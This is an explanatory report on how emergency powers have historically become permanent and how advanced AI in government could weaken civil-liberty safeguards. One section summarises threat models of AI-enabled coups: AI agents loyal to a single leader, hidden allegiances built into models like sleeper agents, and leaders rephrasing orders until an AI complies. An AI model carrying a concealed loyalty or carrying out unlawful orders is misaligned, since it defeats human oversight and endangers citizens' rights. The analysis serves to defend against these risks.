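# Legal and procedural safeguards for civil liberties when governments adopt advanced AI

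## Civil liberties, emergency powers and what advanced AI changes

Civil liberties are freedoms that people hold against the state, such as speech, assembly, privacy, a fair hearing and freedom from arbitrary detention. Democracies protect them by law, but nearly all also let the government restrict them during a war, an uprising or an epidemic. Legal and procedural safeguards limit these restrictions through the wording of emergency clauses, required parliamentary votes, judges' power to release prisoners and auditors' right to see files. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules for governments staffed by humans, and some of the assumptions behind them may stop holding as governments hand part of their work to advanced AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the extreme case, in which a leader with enough capable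 AI needs almost nobody's help to take over a state.

### Ordinary limits and emergency powers

In normal times, a democratic constitution limits a leader's power through rights, the separation of powers and elections. Rights forbid certain acts, such as police holding a person indefinitely without charge. The separation of powers means that parliament makes the law and approves spending, the executive carries out the law, and the courts decide whether the executive stayed within it. Elections let voters remove the leader, and the prospect of losing gives people in office a reason to respect limits that would protect them in opposition. These limits depend on one another. A right to a fair hearing offers little protection if the executive can dismiss the judge, and an election is a poor check if the government can jail the other candidate.

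An emergency power is one that a government may use only when it faces or has declared an exceptional threat. It lets the government act faster by loosening the ordinary limits. The executive may issue decrees without waiting for parliament. Police may search a house without a warrant or detain people without charge. Officials may ban gatherings, and some constitutions let parliament postpone an election in wartime. The US Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge examine the detention, in cases of rebellion or invasion. Human rights treaties allow derogation, a formal and limited suspension of certain rights, but keep others, such as the right not to be tortured, in force throughout.

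All of this assumes that the ordinary limits will come back. Sometimes they do not, and a power granted for an emergency becomes part of ordinary government. Lawyers and political scientists call this normalisation, and it can happen without anyone breaking the law.

### Coup, self-coup and executive aggrandisement

A leader or faction can escape constitutional limits suddenly or gradually. In a coup, soldiers or other insiders take power by force or the threat of it. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a self-coup, a leader already in office unlawfully seizes more power. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes an elected chief executive who suspends the constitution outright to gain power all at once. President Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, closing Congress with the army's support.

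Executive aggrandisement is slower. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power step by step, mostly through formally lawful acts such as a statute that changes how judges are chosen or new rules for the election commission. Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* applies the term to leaders who took control of state bureaucracies, jailed opponents and persecuted opposition parties, and notes that scholars have found executive aggrandisement frequent in recent decades.

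Bermeo found that a democracy's chance of facing any kind of coup fell to a thirty-year low after 1995 and, despite a slight later rise, stayed well below its 1960s level. Self-coups also declined, while aggrandisement and election manipulation grew. Safeguards designed only to stop military coups therefore miss the more common danger. Bermeo drew some comfort from the change, since the newer kinds of backsliding are easier to reverse and the dictatorships that follow are milder and shorter. But reversing backsliding requires an opposition that can still organise, and officials who will obey a court or accept an election result.

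### The check that no constitution writes down

A president depends on other people to draft decrees, make arrests, guard buildings and move money, and any of them can refuse, delay or leak. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson and his deputy resigned instead, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The resignations turned the dismissal into a scandal, and a new special prosecutor was at work within weeks. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, had by then spent months leaking information about the affair to a reporter. Delay can matter as much as refusal, as it did in South Korea in December 2024, when soldiers and police carried out martial-law orders half-heartedly.

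Forethought says that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been "a crucial check on ..." throughout history. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, and this dependence spreads power through society. Needing other people's help also makes plotting dangerous, because anyone a plotter approaches may report it. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely see coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

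Officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, but this check does not always work. Nixon needed only one willing official, and found one on his third attempt. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. The check is also open to a fair democratic objection, because officials who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful one from an elected government. A leader can therefore have respectable reasons for wanting staff who follow orders, and can start to automate the civil service without intending to seize power.

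### How AI could remove it

Forethought's report is about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions. The agents Forethought has in mind outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. With robots, they could also do physical work. The report describes three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader, in the sense that it puts that leader's instructions first. This could begin innocently, with an agency giving AI agents the work of clerks and lawyers because the agents are cheaper and faster, and not replacing the people who leave. The agents may all be copies of one model under one set of instructions, so whoever writes the instructions directs the whole office. If those instructions rank the leader's orders above everything else, nobody is left to refuse an order that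 once needed the consent of a thousand people.

Forethought imagines an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Forethought does not treat this as the default outcome, since it expects a good deal of pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. It worries most about crises, when a head of state might deploy AI under emergency powers while parliament and the public have little chance to scrutinize it.

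Hidden loyalty is harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve the institution that bought it. For example, a chief executive who has replaced an AI company's engineers with obedient AI could tell those systems to build a concealed allegiance into the next model. That model could pass the allegiance on to its successors, and years later the army could buy a descendant that clears the security tests. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, however, Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to build it into a prominent system unnoticed. The risk therefore depends on whether methods of concealment improve faster than methods of detection. Forethought leaves that open, but points out that outside auditors may have weaker AI than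 the company they audit, and less access to its models and training data.

The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, can do harm even where human staff stay in their posts. A few executives or officials might have the strongest systems to themselves, while parliament, the courts and the opposition have only weaker ones. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, or a government could merge them into one project, and the people in charge could then restrict access on security grounds. Such a group could use its systems to plan election campaigns, break into military networks or search the constitution for loopholes. It could also use them to help create the other two risk factors, for instance by asking how to overcome the army's objections to systems loyal to the group.

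The most immediate threat to civil liberties described in the report may be the selective use of existing legal powers. Governments seldom use many of these powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully and choose whom to target. Tax audits, licensing inspections and prosecutions for minor offences could all fall on opponents. The leader would not need robot soldiers, and each act might be lawful on its own.

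The full coup scenario is a forecast, and nobody has taken over a state in this way. Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies have widely deployed such systems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no government is known to run its army or civil service without people. Elected leaders, however, had eroded checks on their power many times before they had AI to help, and that record alone is enough to justify most safeguards. The forecast is more useful for deciding how soon to act and for identifying which safeguards would fail without the staff who carry them out.

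### What governments use frontier AI for in 2026

The United States has put the most detail on record, and its armed forces have moved fastest. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff use commercial models, now including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In September, a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost daily. About 80,000 were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. But *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official in the same week.

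Much of this is office work. Harper reports that staff have built 100,000 agents on the portal. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes an official who could not build any and who finished four hours of government work in 20 minutes on a home computer. Even office work can affect the checks on government. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, found that Pentagon officials have used the portal to write reports for Congress, which are one of the ways Congress supervises the Pentagon. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes a pilot that applies AI to classification, which determines what military information stays secret.

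AI also works much closer to the use of force. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. Officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. They credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Maven has not removed the human check, because any of its users can still object, but the pace leaves each of them less time for doubt. The Pentagon is also extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau. This matters for civil liberties because presidents and governors deploy the Guard at home.

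Meanwhile, it has become harder for outsiders to tell who is in charge of the Pentagon's AI work. In the autumn the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's website now lists only two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

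The intelligence agencies disclose more about how they are reorganising for AI than about what they do with it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told them to buy AI faster and work more closely with companies. In *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, Collins (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is setting up an AI centre that should be fully running in January 2027, and that the CIA has opened an office for commercial partners. The NSA also plays a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" of them but did not name the companies taking part. Testing by a capable agency is a sensible precaution, but it also gives a secretive part of the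 executive an early view of systems that legislators and judges may not see for months. This is a mild form of the unequal access that worries Forethought.

Police use of AI is harder to summarize because the United States has some 18,000 separate police agencies, which buy their own tools. Since 2024, more agencies have begun using AI to draft incident reports. Axon, a maker of body cameras, sells software that turns a camera's audio into a draft, which the officer corrects and signs. Prosecutors and defence lawyers rely on these reports, so an uncorrected error in the draft can end up in a defendant's court case.

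### AI as a restraint on leaders

The same technology could constrain a leader more than human staff do. Forethought recommends that developers train systems to obey the law, log and later review how people use them, and have the systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. A leader can pressure an official to follow an illegal order by threatening their job, pension or perhaps family, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. A well-kept log also records who asked for what and when, even if officials forget conversations or shred memos. And if every copy of a system refuses the same order, a president cannot keep asking lower-ranking officials until one agrees, as Nixon did.

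A president could, however, try different wordings of an order until an AI system complies. Forethought concedes that it is hard to make AI systems resist determined manipulation, and that a leader might use AI to craft a legal justification that another system would accept. The legality of some orders is also unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis, when parliament, president and courts may each claim to be right. The safeguards also depend on who can change the system's settings and who reads its logs. If the leader's own office does both, it can use the logs to find disloyal staff.

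Law-following AI, an agent that refuses unlawful actions even when its user orders them, would be most useful against a coup or self-coup, where the illegality is plain. It would do much less against executive aggrandisement, in which the leader changes the law before giving the order. Emergency powers make this problem worse, because a valid declaration makes lawful some orders that would otherwise be unlawful. A law-following agent would carry out those orders at once, in every office where it runs, whereas a human police force would include some officers who thought the decree wrong and delayed carrying it out. The protection such an agent offers therefore depends heavily on how hard the law makes it to declare and prolong an emergency.

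## How past emergency powers became ordinary rule

States of emergency are common. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in *State of Emergency* (2024) by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, counts at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2014. At least 125 national governments did so during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of these emergencies ended and left little behind. Those that became ordinary government usually did so in one of four ways: the government renewed the emergency indefinitely, copied its powers into permanent statutes, ruled by decree instead of legislation, or used a tool built for the emergency for something else.

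### Endless renewal

Israel has been under a state of emergency since May 1948, when its provisional legislature declared one a few days after independence. Each declaration now lasts at most a year, so the Knesset, Israel's parliament, must vote to renew it, and it always has. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* gives two reasons for this: the view that Israel has been at war throughout, and the fact that some government directives would lapse if the emergency ended. Officials have also come to use emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to national security. The Supreme Court has limited particular regulations but has left the declaration standing. In 2012 it dismissed a civil rights group's petition against the emergency, filed thirteen years earlier.

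El Salvador's emergency began on 27 March 2022, after a wave of more than 80 killings. The Legislative Assembly suspended the right to a legal defence, the limit on how long police may hold someone before a judge sees them, and the privacy of correspondence. On 24 November 2026 it approved the 57th renewal, which runs to 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026). By September the police and army had detained at least 93,162 people, in a country of about six million. La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reports that humanitarian groups have recorded more than 6,400 complaints of abuse and 570 deaths in state custody, most with signs of violence.

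El Salvador has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency despite constitutional limits. The constitution restricts a suspension of rights to 30 days, allows an extension only if the original circumstances continue, and requires three-quarters of the deputies to approve the suspension of defence and detention rights. This is affirmative renewal, a rule that a power lapses unless the legislature votes to keep it. But only three of the 60 deputies belong to the opposition, and in September the other 57 approved the 55th renewal without debate. The decree no longer relied on a wave of murders, but on drug trafficking and attempts to copy the gangs' recruitment methods. Murders have fallen steeply and President Nayib Bukele remains popular, so deputies risk little with voters by renewing the emergency. Some analysts say the emergency also serves to silence critics of the government.

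### Transfer into ordinary law

France kept many of its emergency powers after the state of emergency it declared in 2015 had ended. The government declared the emergency after attackers linked to Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015, using a 1955 statute written for the war in Algeria. It allowed police to search homes, and the interior minister to place people under house arrest, without a judge's approval. The declaration was valid for 12 days. Reynolds's *Empire, Emergency and International Law* lists five extensions by parliament up to December 2016, and a sixth, in July 2017, carried the emergency to 1 November. President François Hollande had said on 14 July 2016 that he would let it expire that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and parliament voted for another six months.

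The first extension also made house arrest easier to impose. Kilpatrick (2020), in *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent*, explains that the minister previously had to show that a person's activity was dangerous. After November 2015, the minister needed only serious reasons to believe that the person's behaviour posed a threat. The authorities used the power against environmental activists during that winter's climate conference in Paris, though most of the people they searched or confined were Muslims.

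The searches produced little as a measure against terrorism. Police had carried out 3,289 by February 2016, and Reynolds reports that five led to a referral to the anti-terrorism prosecutor. Kilpatrick cites government figures for slightly fewer searches, which include 492 weapons found and 382 house arrests, with most prosecutions concerning weapons, drugs or stolen goods. Almost two-thirds of the searches took place in the first two weeks. The raids may still have disrupted plots that never came to court, but a parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2016 that the emergency's effect on security had been limited and had quickly faded. Parliament extended the emergency twice more after the Nice vote.

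At the end of October 2017, parliament passed a statute that kept several of the powers. The government had told the Council of State, its legal adviser, that it wanted to strengthen the authorities' tools permanently, outside the temporary framework of an emergency. Johnson lists restrictions on a person's movements, the closure of places of worship and security perimeters among the powers that survived. Parliament softened some of the powers, for example by requiring a judge's approval for home searches. It also attached a sunset clause to the most disputed measures, so that they would expire at the end of 2020 unless parliament renewed them. Parliament postponed the date and then, in July 2021, removed it.

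Emergency powers are harder to oppose once they become ordinary law than when they must be renewed. While the emergency lasted, France had to notify the Council of Europe and the United Nations that it was derogating from human rights treaties, and ministers had to justify the emergency to parliament every few months. Both duties ended once the powers were in an ordinary statute, and opponents then needed a majority to repeal them.

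Britain took much longer to make its emergency powers permanent. In November 1974, bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, and within days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in a single sitting. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced it, called it "draconian". The Provisional IRA, the armed group behind the campaign, had declared a ceasefire before the Act first came up for renewal in May 1975. MPs still renewed it because violence might resume, as it did in 1976. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting the powers until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them with permanent ones, by which time most of the armed groups in Northern Ireland had been on ceasefire for years.

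Ní Cheallacháin's *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers* examines 85 House of Commons debates on counterterrorism between 1973 and 2019 to see how emergency powers became normal. The main debate on the 1974 bill lasted six hours and had 42 speeches. Renewal debates averaged 13 speeches and lasted two hours at most. Of the 667 MPs who spoke, half took part in only one debate, usually just after an attack, and a fifth took part in four or more. MPs never agreed on what the powers were for. When violence fell, supporters said the Act was working and opponents said it was no longer needed, so no result could settle the argument. A minister who let the Act lapse would also have taken the blame for the next bombing.

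Ní Cheallacháin also found that parliamentary oversight helped make the powers permanent. Most MPs accepted renewal, so they worked on improving reviews and appeals, which made the Act look more like normal law. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the Act for the government, concluded that it made "little sense" to have special powers against terrorism from only one source, and recommended extending them to international terrorism. International terrorists did not threaten the life of the nation at the time. The extension only made the law tidier and less obviously anti-Irish. Fixing the worst features of an emergency law helps the people it affects, but may also remove the best arguments for ending it.

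### Rule by decree

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend seven named rights and take "necessary measures" to restore public order. The Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, could cancel any such measure by majority vote. The constitution also called for a statute to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, at first against uprisings and later to deal with inflation and other economic problems.

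Its use changed in 1930, when Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget. President Paul von Hindenburg issued the budget by decree, and in July the Reichstag voted to cancel it. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again. In the September election, the Nazi party rose from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, afraid that another election would go even worse, stopped voting to cancel Brüning's decrees. The Reichstag still had its veto but no longer dared to use it. Historians' counts differ slightly, but the usual figures are these:

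| Year | Statutes passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

In 1932 the Reichstag sat on only 13 days. Brüning and his successors were not trying to build a Nazi dictatorship, and some of their decrees dealt with a real financial collapse. But by January 1933, when Adolf Hitler became chancellor, Germans had been governed mainly by presidential decree for two years, and officials and judges were used to carrying out the decrees.

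On 27 February 1933, fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber. The next day President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended personal liberty, freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and the privacy of post and telephone. It let the national government take over the powers of the German states. It gave detainees no right to a hearing and applied "until further notice". Police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents within weeks. The Enabling Act of March 1933 then gave the cabinet the power to make laws, but the decree remained the legal basis for detention without trial until 1945.

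Turkey's government ruled by decree after a failed coup in July 2016. The constitution at the time allowed the government, during a declared emergency, to issue decrees with the force of law on matters the emergency made necessary. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the government used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that gave the president more power. The emergency expired in July 2018, and parliament immediately passed a law that kept some of the emergency powers for three more years.

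A leader may not need to declare an emergency to rule by decree. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments treat executive decrees as a substitute for a state of emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018 and 2019 and issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A safeguard that takes effect only when someone declares an emergency would not apply in such a case.

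### Reuse of emergency technology

In March 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and later a wearable token that recorded which other users a person had been near. Ministers promised that health officials would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly four in five residents had joined, partly because many public places were going to require it. That month the government told parliament that police could demand the data under the ordinary Criminal Procedure Code, and that they had already done so in a murder investigation. This was legal because the police had a general power to demand evidence and the promise had never been written into a statute.

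After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. The law narrowed the existing police power but still allowed more than was originally promised. Singapore retired the system in 2023 and deleted its identifiable data, except for records from the murder case.

Officials in China used a similar system against protesters. Health codes, which people showed on their phones, were green for those free to move about and red for those who had to quarantine. In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to protest, many found that their codes had turned red, though they had no known exposure to the virus. A red code kept them off trains and out of public buildings. A government investigation found that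 local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the authorities punished five officials.

The public learned of the Zhengzhou case because depositors compared their phones. A few officials could confine more than a thousand people by changing their records, without a new emergency declaration. A parliament that votes on whether to renew an emergency may therefore never vote on what happens to the emergency's databases. France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance at the 2024 Olympics raised the same concern about a tool introduced for one occasion.

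### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

These cases are well known because the powers lasted or officials abused them, so they cannot show how often emergencies do lasting damage. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It used scores from V-Dem, a Swedish research project that measures democracy by surveying country experts. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, which suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis.

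Both figures are relative. If a democracy's risk of serious decline in a given year were 4 percent, a 75 percent rise would take it to 7 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without serious decline. In their article for Good Authority, Lührmann and Rooney counted 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown and said they had allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. They added that when serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86 percent of the time.

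None of this proves that the emergencies caused the decline. Emergency powers may give a leader the means to weaken democracy. But a leader already seeking more power may also declare an emergency to help get it, or a war or wave of unrest may cause both the declaration and the decline. The 2019 paper allowed for more than one of these explanations, comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

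Natural disasters partly test whether declaring an emergency itself harms democracy, because governments do not choose when disasters happen. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) compared each of 170 countries with itself over time from 1960 to 2019. Emergencies declared because of armed conflict or mass protest were associated with weaker democratic institutions, those declared after terrorist attacks with no difference, and those declared after natural disasters with stronger institutions. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* looked only at consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and also found decline after emergencies with domestic human causes but not after natural disasters.

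The positive result for disasters warrants caution. Rydén and colleagues found that disaster emergencies were associated with a score about 0.22 higher on an electoral democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. That seems far too large to be the effect of a declaration, and countries may simply be more likely to declare disaster emergencies in their more democratic periods. Disaster emergencies may also involve different powers, such as moving supplies and evacuating towns, so their good record is weak evidence about detention without trial. A determined leader can also exploit a disaster. Rafael Trujillo, the new president of the Dominican Republic, used a 1930 hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for decades.

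Other evidence suggests that motives matter. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, another chapter of their book, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declared more disaster emergencies where the constitution made them easier to declare. This made no such difference to emergencies over political turmoil, which were more common during economic crises. Leaders in political trouble seem to declare emergencies whatever the rules. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries and found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to disapprove. El Salvador fits this explanation too, since Bukele's majority had replaced the country's top constitutional judges in May 2021, ten months before the emergency began.

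But the law also matters. Bjørnskov and Voigt coded 351 constitutions on 31 features and built an index of how much extra power each gives a government in an emergency. Across 850 emergencies, they found that many countries quickly returned to their earlier level of rights and institutional quality, while others took a very long time or may never have returned. The return took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power. They also found that the easier an emergency was to call, the more it harmed basic human rights. A leader's intentions alone would not explain these differences, although countries that give their leaders strong emergency powers may differ in other ways too.

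Leaders who want more power are probably quicker to declare emergencies, and emergency powers then help them get it. The coup attempt in Turkey was real, but the government would have struggled to dismiss 140,000 people without emergency decrees. If so, stricter rules will not stop every such leader from declaring an emergency, but they can reduce what the leader gains from it.

Democracy scores can also miss the kind of harm done in France and Britain. Rydén and colleagues found no effect from emergencies declared after terrorism, while Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2020 study found that such emergencies generally brought substantially more repression. Both may be right, because police can raid the homes of a minority while elections remain free and newspapers keep publishing. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by expanding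 the security state and poisoning politics, more than through emergency powers as such.

### The ratchet debate

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, gives the best-known account of why crisis powers last. Higgs argued that the US government grew in a ratchet pattern through two world wars and the Great Depression, taking on new powers in each crisis and afterwards giving up only some of them. The rest lasted, he argued, because new agencies had staff and clients who wanted them to continue, courts had issued rulings that later governments could cite, and the public had become used to the new powers. For example, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president control over foreign exchange dealings. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on this wartime law to close every bank in the country during a peacetime panic.

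The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet as an account of civil liberties, most fully in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that nobody had explained why restrictions should be easy to add and hard to remove when the same voters and legislators decide both. They saw a cycle in American history instead. The government restricted liberties during the Civil War, both world wars and the early Cold War and relaxed the restrictions afterwards, and Americans had more civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. They added that a power may survive a crisis because people have found it useful. Writers who list only the powers that stayed will overstate how often emergency powers become permanent.

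Many emergency powers did end. Britain closed its internment camps in Northern Ireland in 1975, and India's Emergency ended in 1977 after voters removed the government that had declared it. The US government let most interned Japanese Americans leave the camps by 1946, and Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988. Britain introduced wartime identity cards in 1939 but kept them after the war, and police began routinely demanding them from motorists. In 1951 judges criticised the practice in the case of Clarence Willcock, a driver who had refused to show his card, and a new government abolished the cards the next year.

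COVID restrictions are the largest test, because so many governments imposed them at once. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned that 48 countries faced a high risk of democratic decline, and pointed to Hungary, whose parliament had let the prime minister rule by decree indefinitely. Yet most restrictions on movement and gatherings ended within about three years. England lifted its last domestic restrictions in February 2022, and most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired a month later. Italy's state of emergency ended that March, and France's special health emergency regime ended that summer. The US national emergency ended in April 2023.

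Governments have not always obeyed the law during emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful because the government ignored the rules for declaring, using or ending them. Autocracies had a worse record than democracies, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions. In July 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency to order the first lockdown, which had ended a year earlier. Even in countries where the powers later ended, ministers evidently set aside constitutional limits quite easily when they believed they were saving lives.

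Crisis powers sometimes recede, so they do not follow a strict ratchet. But Posner and Vermeule's pendulum, in which powers grow in a crisis and shrink afterwards, fits the United States better than it fits El Salvador, Israel or Turkey. Even in the United States some powers stayed. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 after the First World War but kept the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors still use. Freedom can also recover for most people but not for everyone. French citizens in general were about as free in 2018 as in 2014, but those whom the interior ministry suspected of extremism were not. Reynolds argues that emergency rule was never an exception for colonised peoples and their descendants, so asking whether a country returns to normal wrongly assumes that normal was the same for everyone. France created its emergency law for Algeria in 1955 and was using it in mainland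 France by 1961, when police enforced a curfew against Algerians in Paris and massacred people who marched against it.

### What separates powers that ended from powers that stayed

Most of the powers that ended dealt with a threat that had a recognisable end, such as a war or a surge of COVID patients in hospitals. A campaign against terrorism or gangs has no such end. Governments can cite quiet months as evidence that the powers work, and an attack as evidence that the country still needs them. France extended its emergency past its planned end because of the attack in Nice, and Britain kept its Act in force despite a ceasefire. Drafters can reduce this problem by defining in advance what would count as the end, though ministers who fear being blamed for an attack will want to keep the definition vague.

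How long emergency powers lasted also depended on whom they affected. Lockdowns affected nearly every voter and closed businesses whose owners had political influence, so governments had strong reasons to lift them. The British law fell mainly on Irish people, the French raids on Muslims and the Salvadoran arrests on young men in poor districts. Most voters were little affected by these powers and may have felt safer. This difference probably explains more than the wording of the laws does. Britain's Coronavirus Act and El Salvador's constitution both set time limits, but only Britain's MPs faced a public that wanted the restrictions lifted.

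A time limit also needs someone able to enforce it. Peltz found abuse less likely where emergency provisions were well designed and the country had an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government. El Salvador follows its 30-day limit as written, but the limit has not restrained the government, because the governing party controls the assembly and has replaced the judges. Weimar Germany's parliament had a veto, but the president could dissolve parliament for using it. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that rights and institutions took longer to recover after an emergency where the constitution had given the executive more power, which is a reason to limit the powers themselves as well as their duration.

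Finally, emergency powers lasted when other things came to depend on them. Israel cannot end its state of emergency without first replacing the rules that rely on it, and those rules may multiply the longer it waits. Existing databases and equipment have a similar effect because officials find new uses for them. Governments avoided this when they removed the tool along with the power. Britain abolished its identity cards and Singapore deleted its contact-tracing data, so a later government that wanted either would have had to rebuild it and defend it in public.

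## Writing the rules for declaring and ending an emergency

Drafters of an emergency law must decide what counts as an emergency, who may declare one, which powers the declaration grants, how long those powers last and who can renew them. Many laws cover these points but make no provision for the databases, detention orders and AI models that remain after the emergency ends.

### Defining an emergency

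The main American statute on emergencies, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, does not define "emergency" and leaves the president to decide what counts as one. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found in 1973 that four old emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. The Act ended all four, the journalist Becky Little recounts, and set up a procedure for declaring new ones. Donald Trump later used emergency powers to fund a border wall, and Joe Biden used them to forgive student loans. Bauer and Goldsmith (2024) object in *Emergency Powers Reform Advances* that neither president was responding to a sudden danger that called for quick action.

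The parties that amended West Germany's constitution in 1968 wanted emergency powers without another Article 48. They wrote several narrow emergencies, each with its own trigger and its own powers:

| Situation | Who decides | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster or grave accident | The affected state, or the federal government if the danger crosses state borders | Help from other states' police and from soldiers |
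| Internal threat to the democratic order | The affected state or the federal government | Federal direction of state police and, as a last resort, soldiers against armed insurgents |
| State of tension | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of votes cast | Stand-by defence laws |
| State of defence, for an armed attack | The Bundestag by two-thirds, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states | Wider federal law-making, and police detention without a judge for up to four days |

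Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, so a chancellor could not use dissolution as Hindenburg did in 1930. But a crisis may fit none of these narrow definitions, or may fit one that the government would rather not declare. When left-wing militants kidnapped the employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer in 1977, parliament rushed through an ordinary statute that let officials cut prisoners off from each other and from their lawyers. Germany also fought COVID-19 under its infection statute, and in 2021 the Bundestag made the special powers in that statute depend on a fresh vote every three months.

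A definition of an emergency also needs someone outside the government to apply it. In a chapter on American emergency powers, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin conclude that reform requires both new legislation and judges who do not defer to the president. India once had a vague definition and a court that would not review how the government applied it.

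### India's Emergency and its repair

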